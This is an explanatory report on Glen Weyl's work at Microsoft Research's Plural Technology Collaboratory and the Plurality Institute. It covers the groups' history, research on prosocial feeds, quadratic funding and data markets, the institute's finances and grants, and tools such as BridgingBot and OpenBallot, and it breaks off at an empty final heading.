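# Glen Weyl's roles at Microsoft Research and the Plurality Institute

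## What is Glen Weyl's job at Microsoft, and how did it come about?

E. Glen Weyl is an American economist who founded and leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a research group at Microsoft. He also co-founded and chairs the Plurality Institute, a small nonprofit in San Francisco. He received his doctorate from Princeton in 2008. Readers outside economics know him mainly for *Radical Markets* (2018), in which he and the law professor Eric Posner proposed new rules for voting and owning property. That same year he founded RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that develops and spreads such rules. *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) describes RadicalxChange's current aim as participatory governance for the age of AI.

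### Plurality and plural technologies

Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, use the word "plurality" for a direction in which they want technology to develop. Weyl, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, define it as a future in which technology "enables, recognizes and empowers trust and collaboration across social diversity". Plural technologies are the tools for reaching that future. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* (2022) defines them broadly as technologies that support diverse communities and help them work together, which can include voting rules, cryptographic identity systems and methods for ranking social media posts.

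Pol.is, a tool for large public consultations, is one of the clearer cases. An organiser poses a question, and participants answer with short statements. Others can agree, disagree or pass on each statement but cannot reply to it, which removes the usual way for quarrels to start. The software compares voting records, groups people who vote alike, and highlights the statements that win support in every group.

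If a town's 1,000 participants split into a group of 800 and a group of 200, a statement accepted by 700 people in the large group and nobody in the small one has 70% support. A second statement, accepted by 500 people in the large group and 140 in the small one, has 64%. An ordinary poll ranks the first statement higher, but Pol.is favours the second because a majority of each group accepts it. In Taiwan, the public consultation process vTaiwan used Pol.is in 2015 to work out rules for Uber. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* lists both Pol.is and vTaiwan among the civic tools that Weyl's group studies and supports.

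Weyl contrasts plurality with another goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Pol.is works without AGI because its software counts and sorts votes while the participants make the judgements.

### Researcher and adviser, 2014 to 2022

Before Microsoft, Weyl was a junior fellow at Harvard and then an assistant professor at the University of Chicago. The most complete dates for his Microsoft roles are in a copy of his LinkedIn profile on the site of Icebreaker Labs, a third party. According to the profile, he joined Microsoft as a researcher in July 2014, moved to the Office of the Chief Technology Officer in September 2019, and began his Collaboratory role in October 2022. Microsoft's own pages support the last date. The two earlier dates come only from the profile, but they are consistent with biographies from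 those years.

Weyl began as a fairly conventional corporate economist. The Becker Friedman Institute at Chicago describes him as a senior researcher at Microsoft Research New England, with interests in price theory, competition and public economics. His largest project was quadratic voting, which lets people show how much they care about an issue as well as which side they take. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n*² credits, so one vote uses one credit, two use four and three use nine. Voters can therefore cast more votes on the issues they care about most, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last and leaves fewer for the rest of the ballot. Weyl and Posner also founded a start-up, Collective Decision Engines, based on quadratic voting. By the time Weyl was chairing RadicalxChange, he had become a principal researcher, according to *Glen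 Weyl*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

In 2019 Weyl moved from the labs to the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, which brought him closer to the company's management. Scott drives the technical vision behind the company's mission, according to Microsoft's *Kevin Scott*. During Weyl's time there, Scott was also executive vice president for technology and research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Kevin Scott*. His office included advisers who would have fitted badly into a product team, such as Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier's title in Microsoft's *Jaron Lanier* is Office of the Chief Technical Officer Prime Unifying Scientist, or "Octopus". Weyl's title used the same joke: Office of the Chief Technology Officer Political Economist and Social Technologist, or OCTOPEST.

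Weyl's duties are less clear than his title. According to the University of British Columbia's *Glen Weyl*, a biography from those years, he advised Microsoft's senior leaders on macroeconomics, geopolitics and the future of technology. He reported to Fatima Kardar, who worked under Scott, and collaborated closely with Lanier and another colleague, Lila Tretikov. The Foresight Institute's *Glen Weyl* adds that he helped design and carry out the company's social commitments, and a biography from the bank Santander says he also managed a research group.

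*Special Projects Division*, a retrospective page on Weyl's personal website, lists his subjects as geopolitics, macroeconomics and Web3. Web3 refers to online services built on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. According to a later Microsoft Research biography, he led Web3 technical strategy in the office. So he seems to have been a general adviser whose role in Web3 went beyond advising. None of these accounts names a decision that Microsoft made because of him, so his influence on the company in this period is difficult to judge.

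Two of Weyl's outside projects from these years influenced his later work. He co-chaired a Covid-19 task force at Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics with the political theorist Danielle Allen, who later became a partner of the Collaboratory. In 2022 he published "Decentralized Society: Finding Web3's Soul" with Puja Ohlhaver and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The paper proposed "soulbound" tokens, which record a person's memberships and credentials and which the holder cannot sell or give away. Most Web3 projects at the time used tokens that people bought to resell.

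### From decentralised to plural

Microsoft Research created the web page for Weyl's new group on 20 October 2022, the same month he changed jobs, according to his LinkedIn profile. The group was first called the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory and belonged to Special Projects, a part of Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research says Special Projects works on the boundary between engineering and research and picks problems in which everyone on the planet has a potential stake. Other Special Projects work included ElectionGuard, software for making elections easier to verify.

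The name and the programme both came out of Web3, but the founders, Siddarth and Weyl, were critical of that field. In *Introducing the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory*, they complained that speculation, exploitation and fraud had driven away established institutions, and that people who wanted to abolish central banks and even nation states dominated the discussion. They thought the underlying techniques could still help with real problems, such as moderating online speech without a central authority, using idle computers at a time of chip shortages, and tracing the source of information when AI can generate it. The accompanying statement of principles, Microsoft's *Decentralized social technology collaboratory’s guiding principles*, committed the group to developing Web3 within existing regulation and to aiming for net-zero emissions in its blockchain work.

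On 19 March 2023, five months after creating the page, Microsoft Research relaunched the group under its present name. Weyl and colleagues gave the arrival of generative foundation models as the reason. These are large AI systems, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Their example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. They expected such models to become a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity, but to spread much faster. They argued that deception would become easier and more convincing as machines became harder to tell from people, and that society would need new institutions and habits that developed as fast as the models did. The Collaboratory's task was to find out how plural technologies could help.

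Apart from the name, the group changed less than the announcement suggests. Siddarth and Weyl had already listed the governance of large models among their five lines of work, and had justified their research on digital identity by the need to authenticate what such models produce. Much of the agenda carried over, including identity, payment for the people who create data, and the sharing of computing power across many machines. The line of work on blockchain's environmental costs disappeared, and new ones on society and on politics and governance took up more of the programme. Siddarth and Weyl had first hoped to build the world's largest and strongest research group in "decentralized technology", and in the second announcement Weyl and colleagues kept that ambition but changed the field to "plural technology". Weyl now says the group has achieved this, but the claim is hard to test because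 he and his collaborators largely defined the field.

The relaunch seems to have been mainly a change of emphasis. AI, previously one of several topics, became the reason for the group's existence, while blockchains became one of its tools rather than a main focus. This was also a sensible way to present the work inside Microsoft in the spring of 2023, though Weyl and his colleagues did not give that as a motive.

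### What a collaboratory is

"Collaboratory" blends "collaboration" and "laboratory", and it describes the arrangement fairly well. It has a small core, a wide circle of Microsoft employees who lend their names and some of their time, and organisations outside the company. In the 2023 announcement they signed, Weyl, Shrey Jain, Karen Easterbrook and Jason Entenmann wrote of bringing together "dozens" of Microsoft researchers, from economists to cryptographers.

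Microsoft Research lists 62 people as related to the group, among them Lanier, Tretikov, the economists Markus Mobius and David Rothschild, and the cryptographer Srinath Setty. They are not all staff of the group. The Catalyst Lab, the part of Microsoft Research to which the Collaboratory now belongs, lists 51 people for all its work, and only five names appear on both lists: Weyl, Easterbrook, Kim Laine, Weishung Liu and Christian Paquin. The core may be smaller still, since some of these five could be on the lab's list because of its separate cryptography programme.

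The group's outside partners have changed along with its interests. The four founding partners were Harvard's Safra Center, a UC Berkeley centre for decentralised technology, the accounting firm EY, and Protocol Labs, which designs systems for storing files across many independent computers. The relaunch kept all four and added the Plurality Institute, the Web3-focused investment firm Haun Ventures, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology.

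Harvard launched an allied research network called GETTING-Plurality on the same day. Allen leads the network, which studies how democracies should govern new technologies and how those technologies might improve democratic government. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality* lists Weyl among the network's senior advisers, fellows and researchers, and Microsoft Research among its partners.

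The Collaboratory connects Microsoft to people outside it, but many of them were already in Weyl's own circle. Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote the Collaboratory's first announcement, is listed under both the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research in a paper Weyl co-wrote (Allen, Frankel and colleagues, 2023). By November 2026, the partners that Microsoft Research named were RadicalxChange, GETTING-Plurality, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Plurality Institute, and the Faith, Family and Technology Network, which works with religious communities. The list did not include EY, Protocol Labs or Haun Ventures. Weyl founded or co-founded three of the five named partners and has advised a fourth.

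### The Catalyst Lab

The group's place in the company has shifted again. On 6 March 2026, Microsoft Research created a page for the Catalyst Lab, with Chris White as director and Weyl among its people. According to Microsoft Research's *Catalyst Lab* (2026), the lab takes valuable but uncertain problems from basic theory to working code. Its five areas of focus are memory and data systems for AI, security tools, the analysis of complex signals such as sound or brain data, cryptography, and "sociotechnical AI", which concerns how AI systems deal with people, institutions and communities. The Collaboratory presumably belongs to this last area.

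The new Catalyst Lab seems to have absorbed at least part of Special Projects. The picture at the top of the lab's page comes from GraphRAG, a Special Projects technique for analysing large collections of text. GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy took over from Peter Lee as head of Microsoft Research in March 2026, but nothing published connects that change with the lab.

In April 2026, Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* page still described the group as a Special Project. Weyl's own website did so as late as August, most likely because he had not updated it. By November, new text on the group's page placed it in the Catalyst Lab.

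His own post appears to have stayed the same throughout. Noema's July 2026 author's note, *E. Glen Weyl*, says he "founded and helps lead" the Collaboratory, but the magazine uses the same phrase for his three nonprofits, so it probably does not mean his role had shrunk. In September 2026 his Microsoft Research staff profile, *E. Glen Weyl*, listed him as founder and research lead.

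## What does the Plural Technology Collaboratory research?

The Collaboratory studies how software can help communities talk, make decisions and share money, and how AI affects all of this. When Weyl and colleagues relaunched the group in 2023, they divided its work into five "pillars". Microsoft Research also lists five areas in its 2026 description, but only two closely match an earlier pillar.

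| 2023 pillar | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verifiability and provenance: cryptographic checks on content and identity | One item under "sociotechnical grand challenges" |
| Economy: payment for creators' data, and tokens designed to discourage speculation | Data dignity has its own area; the tokens are gone |
| Society: flexible badges for educational achievement | Education is one of the grand challenges |
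| Politics and governance: tools for deliberation and collective decisions | Continues as civic and democratic technology |
| Organisation of production: spreading AI computation across many machines and training on private data | Gone, apart from a mention of data governance |
| No equivalent | Communal and organisational alignment |
| No equivalent | Technology for Religious Empowerment |

The pillar on production relied on two systems from Protocol Labs, and may have gone because Protocol Labs is no longer a listed partner.

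Communal and organisational alignment means building AI that represents the range of views in a group and shows where its members agree. Microsoft Research contrasts this with AI that speaks in a single voice or tells users what they want to hear. The research extends the group's earlier work on social media to conversations with AI.

Both lists are broader than the work under way at any one time. In November 2025, Microsoft Research named only three current projects, on social media, religion and civic engagement. In the civic project, the group mostly advises on tools that governments and parties run, and takes part in experiments with them.

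### Prosocial media

Most social media feeds favour posts that the software expects people to click on, share or answer. *Community by Design* (2025), Weyl's paper with Thorburn, Keulenaar and colleagues, originally titled "Prosocial Media", proposes that feeds instead favour "bridging" posts, which win acceptance across a community's internal divisions, and "balancing" posts, which represent one side of a dispute. The proposal's model is the Hutchins Commission, a 1940s inquiry into the American press that wanted newspapers to give a shared account of events and a fair picture of society's different groups.

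The platform first has to work out which communities exist. It could look at who follows whom, which groups people have joined, what they like and watch, and what a language model infers from their comments. All of these data have gaps. For example, follower networks record only ties between pairs of people, and few people list every group they belong to. Once the platform has found a cluster, it looks for someone to represent it and asks members whether they want to take part. A city government could represent a city, but a protest movement like #MeToo would have no obvious representative.

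Every post would carry a label showing how a community has received it, such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating". Clicking the second label would show leading posts from each side, perhaps with a language model's summary of the arguments. A post could have several labels, so a Republican might learn that Republicans agree on something that divides Americans as a whole.

To rank posts, the software gives each one a score in each community:

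score = interest × (bridging or divisiveness, whichever is higher)

Suppose a post about a new bus route has an interest of 0.5 in a town and a bridging value of 0.8, giving it a score of 0.40. An attack on the mayor, popular with one faction, has an interest of 0.8 and a divisiveness of 0.7, so it scores 0.56 and ranks higher. The formula therefore does not favour agreement over conflict, even though the proposal is meant to reduce polarisation. The safeguards are the label and a matching post from the mayor's supporters. But if the matching post interests fewer people, it will score lower, and the town will see more of the attack than of the reply.

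A person's feed combines the scores from all their communities. The software multiplies each score by the person's devotion to that community and by a weight that the community can pay to increase. It also adds a personal score, which rewards posts that bridge or balance the person's own divided loyalties. Without the personal score, if someone is equally devoted to a town and a church, and each has one post with the same score, each post gets half of the available attention. If the church doubles its weight, its post gets two thirds.

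Communities, subscribers and advertisers would fund the system, generally through small payments each time someone sees a post. Anyone unwilling to pay for a higher weight could accept advertisements instead. Richer communities could buy more of their members' attention, though members could respond by lowering their devotion setting. *Community by Design* also calls for platforms to support poorer communities until they can pay, but it gives no formula for the subsidy.

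Weyl and his co-authors call the design "speculative and untested". They do not know whether communities would find it worth paying for, and they note that only a small minority of users use the more demanding controls that platforms already offer. They also warn that stronger communities can do harm, citing evidence that the Nazi party consolidated power faster in parts of Weimar Germany with more social capital.

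The Collaboratory is developing a prototype with an open-source project called Green Earth. Prosocial Design Network (2025) shared the project's introductory post in October 2025, and Microsoft Research described pilots on several platforms a month later. One is a feed for the social network Bluesky. According to Tang, who has advised the project, users tell a language model what they care about, such as "climate justice" or "biblical creation care", and the model looks for connections between these outlooks when it ranks posts. Tang adds that the model can translate each side's language for the other. Green Earth does not appear to have published any results, so the project has so far shown only that people can build such a feed.

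A field experiment on other ranking methods provides better evidence. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a control group saw the platforms' usual rankings and everyone else saw one of five alternatives. Luke Thorburn worked on both this experiment and *Community by Design*.

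Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation, roughly how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one, by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points. The effect is small, but it would undo about two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side.

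"Diverse Approval", the version closest to Weyl's idea, did not significantly reduce polarisation on its own. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. Promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity had a significant effect only when the software also demoted toxic posts. The other successful version added news from credible outlets with varied politics. With about 1,400 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from Diverse Approval, so I would treat its result as weak evidence against the idea.

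Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, because creators would adapt what they post. A platform-wide change matters even more for *Community by Design*, which depends on people knowing that others in their community see the same posts. Altering a few thousand separate feeds cannot create that knowledge. The experiment also had no community labels or payments, so most of Weyl's design remains untested.

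### Quadratic funding

Weyl's work on crowdfunding has gone further in practice. Quadratic funding, which he helped develop, is a rule for adding money from a matching fund to people's donations:

funding = (sum of the square roots of the gifts)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, with no match.

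The rule addresses a shortfall in voluntary giving. A park benefits everyone nearby, but selfish donors weigh the cost of a gift only against their own enjoyment, so they give too little. Under quadratic funding, if someone has given *c* dollars and the square roots of all the gifts add up to *S*, a small increase in that person's gift raises the project's funding at a rate of *S*/√*c*. For each of the 100 donors above, that is $100 of funding per extra dollar. Donors keep giving until the extra funding is worth only what it costs them, and at that point each person's benefit from the project's last dollar is √*c*/*S*. Those benefits add up to $1 across all the donors, so any further funding would cost more than it is worth to the group.

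This result assumes that donors act independently and that the matching fund is large enough. Collusion breaks the first assumption. Someone with $100 can open 100 accounts, give $1 from each to their own project, and collect $10,000. Real people can do much the same by agreeing to support one another's projects. If the fund cannot pay every match in full and the organisers reduce all matches proportionally, the colluders take money from everyone else.

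*Fair Decisions through Plurality*, by Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), studies the funding rule at Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects, and traces the rule's problems to a model of donors as "isolated and selfish". Their replacement, connection-oriented quadratic funding, accounts for ties between donors. It draws on an idea that Penrose applied to voting in 1946: a larger group should have more weight, but less than in proportion to its size, because its members tend to make the same mistakes.

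In a simplified version, the software adds up the gifts from each group before taking square roots. If the 100 donors of $1 all belong to one group, their gifts count as a single gift of $100 and get no match. If they come from four separate groups of 25, each group's square root is 5, and the project receives (4 × 5)², or $400. The project would still receive $10,000 only if all 100 donors were unconnected. Gitcoin's formula is more complicated, partly because a donor can belong to several groups.

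A close-knit village that honestly wants a new school can look much like a group of colluders, so the correction reduces the match for both. It also depends on the software identifying groups correctly, and colluders have a reason to hide their connections.

Gitcoin used the original rule from 2018 to 2023 and then introduced the new one. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* reports that the new rule had directed $2.9 million to projects. By 2025, Miller and his co-authors put the total at over $4 million and the adoption rate on the platform at 89%. Those figures show that people running funding rounds were willing to use the rule. The evidence that it spends money better is weaker, because the reported gains in social welfare come from simulations whose results depend on assumptions about donors. In *New ACM article*, Miller says he does not think the method is perfect and asks for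 critiques. Summer of Protocols' *Plurality in Practice* describes such variants as promising but says they have had too little experimental testing.

### Paying for training data

Data dignity is the principle that AI companies should credit and pay the people whose data they use. Weyl and Lanier argued for it in *Harvard Business Review*, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, adopted the phrase in 2018.

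Individuals have little power to demand payment for their data, partly because it overlaps with other people's. If one patient refuses to sell her medical records, a developer can learn much the same from similar patients. Weyl and Lanier therefore favour organisations that bargain for many people at once, somewhat like unions. *Community by Design* proposes that online communities do this. They could negotiate over their members' posts and use the income to pay creators or reduce advertising.

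A data market also needs prices. One way to value a source is to train a model with and without it and compare the results, but training a large model even once is expensive. Overlap between sources can also make this comparison misleading. If two newspapers report the same facts, removing either one changes little, even though removing both could matter a lot. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, accounts for overlap by averaging what a source adds to every possible combination of the others. With only 20 sources, an exact calculation could require training more than a million models.

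In the Collaboratory's latest work, Weyl's group and Raul Castro Fernandez of the University of Chicago have designed a market that, according to Microsoft Research, pays fair rates for training data "at almost no added compute cost". To add so little compute, the market would have to avoid all that retraining. It could estimate each source's contribution with a method that uses less compute, or let buyers and sellers agree on prices before training begins. These options imply different ideas of fairness, since a negotiated price depends on bargaining power as well as on how useful the data are. Microsoft Research's summary gives neither the pricing rule nor any cost figures, so it does not establish that the market would be fair or cheap to run.

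### The *Plurality* book and religious communities

The group has also tried out its ideas on a book. Weyl and Tang wrote *Plurality* with an online community on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Microsoft Research calls it the first fully open-source, democratically governed book. The plan in 2023 was to govern it with Gov4Git, which Petar Maymounkov of Protocol Labs designed. Gov4Git uses Git, a program that records every change to a set of files, to support group decisions without the expense of a blockchain. Microsoft Research later called the book's governance software GitRules. The book became a bestseller in Japan and the Dalai Lama endorsed it, but its popularity doesn't show whether shared governance made it better.

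Technology for Religious Empowerment was the newest of the three projects that Microsoft Research listed in 2025. Its premise is that technologists rarely study religious communities, even though these are among the oldest institutions for helping people live by their values. It includes a survey of several faiths, a design programme called Good Faith Design, and "red-teaming" sessions in which faith leaders test AI systems for faults. It also fits the social media proposal, which needs communities with recognised representatives and money to spend. *Community by Design* names organised religions among the first groups that a platform might approach as paying customers.

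## What is the Plurality Institute, and what does it do with its money?

The Plurality Institute is a charity that brings together people who study or build plural technologies, gives small grants, and runs a few software projects. Weyl founded it in 2022 with Rose Bloomin, who had co-founded HandUp, a fundraising platform for homeless and poor people in the United States. The Org's *Rose Bloomin* dates her role from March 2022, seven months before Weyl's group at Microsoft had a web page. The institute has been tax-exempt since February 2023, according to NonprofitScan's *Plurality Institute*.

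### People and aims

Weyl chaired the institute from the start and sat on its first steering committee with four others. Two of them, Tang and Danielle Allen, had already worked with him. The other two were James Evans, who directs the Knowledge Lab at the University of Chicago, and Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley.

On its early website, the Plurality Institute defined plural technologies broadly enough to include offline projects. Its examples were Pol.is, Gitcoin and the Portals Policing Project, in which strangers in different cities talked about the police over life-size video links. It planned an annual three-day conference, smaller symposia and online workshops.

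The mission has since become more practical. In 2023, according to Lucido's *Plurality Institute*, it was to support research and development of plural technologies and so "amplify the power and value of human cognitive diversity". The current version, in Charity Navigator's *Plurality Institute*, is about "technologies that upgrade democracy and support human cooperation at scale" and adds deployment to research and development, which fits an organisation that now has its own voting app.

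Bloomin still appears to run the institute. The Org and the Foresight Institute's *Rose Bloomin* describe her as its executive director, though neither profile is dated. The 2023 tax return instead names Weyl as chief executive, with Malcolm Handley as secretary and David Bloomin as treasurer. All three were unpaid, and Weyl worked two hours a week, so he can hardly have been managing the institute day to day. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists no full-time employees for the institute.

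### Income and spending

The public figures come from databases that copy the institute's tax returns, and the databases sometimes disagree. For 2022, Cause IQ lists only a Form 990-N, a short notice for charities that normally take in $50,000 or less a year. For 2023, Intellispect lists revenue of $335,235 and spending of $88,710, taken from the full return. Lucido lists that year's spending as $0, which must be a mistake, because the institute ended 2023 with $246,525, exactly its revenue minus the spending on Intellispect. This also implies that the institute began the year with no net assets.

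The 2024 figures are less certain. Impala's *Plurality Institute* gives revenue of $666,700 and an operating budget of $299,500, but the revenue figure appears only in a summary written by ChatGPT. That summary calls the institute a biology nonprofit, apparently because its tax classification is "biological and life sciences".

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Probably $50,000 or less | Unknown | Nothing |
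| 2023 | $335,235 | $88,710 | $246,525 |
| 2024 | About $666,700 | About $299,500 | About $367,200 |

Neither Intellispect nor Impala has totals for 2025. If their figures for 2024 are right, the institute finished 2024 with around $614,000, enough for two more years at the same rate of spending.

Most of the institute's 2023 income came from noncash gifts worth $257,750, a category that can include shares and cryptocurrency. Donors also gave about $75,000 in cash. By the end of the year the institute held only cash and savings, so it had evidently sold the noncash gifts. Impala puts the largest grant of 2023 at more than $45,000.

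The institute saved almost three quarters of its 2023 income. Its largest itemised costs were $15,731 for conferences and meetings and $8,137 for travel, and it paid no salaries. Intellispect gives no category for another $57,191, nearly two thirds of all spending. The public figures do not show what that money bought, but it could include grants or payments to contractors.

### Sponsors

Impala lists RadicalxChange, the Foresight Institute and the American Online Giving Foundation as funders of the institute for 2025. The Foresight Institute is a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The American Online Giving Foundation passes on online donations, often made through employers, so it is hard to tell from its name who gave the money. Impala shows further details of the institute's funders only to registered users, and the list may well be longer.

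No public record shows Microsoft giving money to the institute. Microsoft's *Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory* lists the institute as an outside collaborator but doesn't mention funding. Gifts from Microsoft employees, or company money matching them, could reach the institute through an online giving foundation, but there is no evidence that any did. Google is the technology company with a visible connection to the institute's projects. Its charitable arm, Google.org, and its Jigsaw unit, which works on online harms, both supported BridgingBot, the institute's moderation software.

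### The micro-grants

In January 2023, researchers and developers met in Berkeley for a conference on plurality, and 29 projects applied for funding. About a third of the projects used blockchains or studied organisations that use them. Weyl's group at Microsoft still had "decentralized" in its name at the time, so the conference and the group drew on much the same community.

A Stanford team asked for about $25,000 to improve its participatory budgeting platform, on which residents vote on how to spend public money. Cities and other organisations in the United States had used the platform more than 100 times. It let organisers set an overall budget but treated each project separately. The grant would have paid a graduate student for one quarter to add spending limits for categories, so that a city could, for example, prevent spending on parks from using up the whole budget.

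Joel Miller, who also worked on connection-oriented quadratic funding, applied with Leon Erichsen for $10,000. They wanted two months' pay each to develop a version of quadratic voting that accounts for voters' shared backgrounds. Their method would look for clusters in the information voters gave about their identities and use them to encourage compromise between groups. Another $10,000 request was for Ballot Party, a project to build an app that showed voters recommendations from parties, newspapers and ordinary people.

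Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who study bridging, wanted up to $2,500 for better diagrams of how it works. If the institute could give more, up to $10,000 in all, they would put the rest towards a residential research seminar.

These amounts were typical of the 23 proposals with a usable figure, which had a median of $10,000, though one requested $200,000 and another listed its project's entire annual budget of $750,000. Without those two, the requests totaled about $238,000, counting the highest figure where a proposal gave a range. The institute spent $88,710 in total in 2023, so it could have paid for only a small part of what people wanted.

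One award is on public record. In *Bridging Systems* (2023), Ovadya and Thorburn thank the institute for a grant that helped pay for graphics by Tereza Flídrová. This matches their request for diagrams, but they do not say how much they received. Intellispect shows $0 in grants to organisations and individuals in 2023. The institute may have recorded the payment as another type of expense, or another organisation may have handled the money.

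The institute does not appear to have published a list of winners or explained how it chose them. The selection process matters because the applicants and the institute's leaders came from the same small network. Evans, for example, was on a team that sought money for software to promote fact-checks that draw people out of their information bubbles. There is no record of whether that team received any money or who made the decision.

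The institute still awards micro-grants in connection with its workshops, according to its entry, last updated in April 2026, in Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of civic software. No public total of these grants exists for any year.

### BridgingBot and the Reddit experiment

BridgingBot is a social media moderator that uses a large language model to encourage more constructive discussion. The Plurality Institute developed it with support from Harvard, UC Berkeley and the two Google bodies. The work includes a randomised controlled trial, and the institute says it is making all the code and methods public.

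The institute does not appear to have published the trial's design or results, and its description of BridgingBot does not cover what makes the bot step in. Whether the bot works could depend largely on that trigger, because it will irritate people who are merely arguing if it responds to every sharp remark and may be too late to help if it waits for open insults.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether private conversations with a chatbot would improve the behaviour of Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. The team approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven communities agreed to take part, including r/aww, r/india and r/socialskills. The software invited users after a community had removed one of their comments and a separate program had rated it toxic. About 12% of those invited agreed, which gave the researchers 893 unpaid participants.

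The control group agreed to take part but never talked to a bot. The other participants each talked to one of five versions. In the first wave, from August to December 2023, one bot simply discussed why the user's removed comment was inappropriate, another told stories, and a third appealed to the community's rules. All three began by asking why the user had written the comment. Many people became defensive, and some found the bots condescending.

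For the second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and moved the conversation away from the offending comment. One version began by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked about something the user had done online and was not proud of. The share of conversations in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. The new bots may not be the only cause, since only 9% of people accepted the second wave's gentler invitation, compared with 20% in the first. Those who accepted in the second wave may already have been more willing to reflect.

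Some users apologised or said they wanted to change. But over the next four weeks, none of the five versions produced a statistically significant reduction in toxic behaviour compared with the control group. The researchers measured how toxic users' comments were and whether moderators removed more of them. In the second wave, they also checked whether Reddit suspended the accounts. People who had been more hostile before the experiment were less likely to have a good conversation, so the bots may have mainly engaged users whose behaviour least needed to change.

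The experiment does not show that every chatbot of this kind is ineffective. The bots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind today's models, and in a typical conversation each side sent only three messages. With participants spread across six groups, the researchers could also have missed a small benefit. BridgingBot also has a different purpose. If it can calm an argument as it happens, it might improve the discussion without changing anyone's habits.

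The Reddit results are still a good reason to be cautious about early signs of success. If Foote and colleagues had examined only the transcripts, their second set of bots would have looked promising. A convincing trial of BridgingBot would need to measure both how people respond to the bot and what they post afterwards.

### The map of language-model tools

The institute's LLM Map is a directory of more than 70 tools that use large language models to support public discussion, arranged by what they do. It came out of a February 2025 workshop that the institute ran with the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion. More than 70 researchers and technologists attended, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *LLMs Tools for Public Discourse*. The Prosocial Design Network helped with an accompanying report.

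Members of a chatbot project at the University of Notre Dame, for example, prepared a poster for the workshop. Students there began building the chatbot in 2022 to answer hate speech, and the Kroc Institute's *AI for Public Discourse* describes how they struggled both to detect such speech and to write replies that suited the context.

The map is probably the institute's most useful product for other researchers. It costs little to produce and can keep people from building a tool that already exists. But a tool's inclusion on the map is no evidence that it improves public discussion, and the Reddit experiment shows how easily a plausible tool can fail. The map will soon be out of date unless someone keeps adding to it.

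### OpenBallot

OpenBallot is an app that helps people fill in long ballots. Californians often vote on many local offices and ballot measures as well as the main contests, and OpenBallot's makers say many voters skip important items because ballots are so long and complex. Newspapers, unions, political clubs and other groups publish voting guides, but people have to find and compare them. OpenBallot collects the guides in one place, where voters can choose sources they trust, compare their recommendations on each item side by side, and record their own choices.

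In *OpenBallot*, Sysiak announced a launch with more than 60 guides covering the whole San Francisco ballot, apparently for the November 2024 election. Civic Tech Field Guide's *OpenBallot* calls the pilot successful but gives no user numbers. By April 2026 the project was raising money to cover elections across California.

The institute is OpenBallot's parent organisation, and its charitable status lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxes. OpenBallot says it is funded entirely by donations. OpenBallot's *Helping voters find, create, and share voter guides* proposes going beyond displaying guides by giving groups statistics on how many people view and share their recommendations, and by using voters' choices to improve polling before an election.

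The app closely resembles the 2023 Ballot Party proposal, but there is no public evidence that the institute funded the proposal or that the app grew out of it.

OpenBallot fits the institute's mission of upgrading democracy better than the institute's older aim of connecting people who disagree, because a voter can choose to follow only like-minded groups and never see an opposing view. Pol.is searches for statements that win support across groups. OpenBallot could similarly highlight recommendations on which rival guides agree, but its published list of features does not include this.

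### Is the institute still independent?

In 2026 RadicalxChange described itself as "now the home of the movement that Plurality extended". "Plurality" here more likely means Weyl and Tang's idea, or their book, than the institute. RadicalxChange does not mention a merger with the institute, and Bloomin is not among its three listed staff, who are Jess Scully, Jack Henderson and Paula Berman.

The institute also has its own tax number and charitable registration. Cause IQ classes it as independent, and the Civic Tech Field Guide listed it as active in April 2026. Microsoft Research names the two organisations separately among its partners. They therefore appear to be legally separate charities.

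RadicalxChange and the institute also do different work, though both promote plurality. RadicalxChange runs projects with governments and other organisations, including the Colorado legislature and a group of 500 Indonesian newsrooms that bargain collectively with AI companies. The institute concentrates on researchers and experimental software, but it seems to be organising less of its own programme than it once planned. The dated events on its home page for spring 2026 were other organisations' conferences, such as the Code for America Summit.

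The institute is legally separate but not independent of Weyl's wider network. He founded both the institute and RadicalxChange, another charity, which was one of the institute's funders in 2025. The size of that grant is not public, so it is unclear whether the institute could easily do without it.

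## Is this work an alternative to building AGI?

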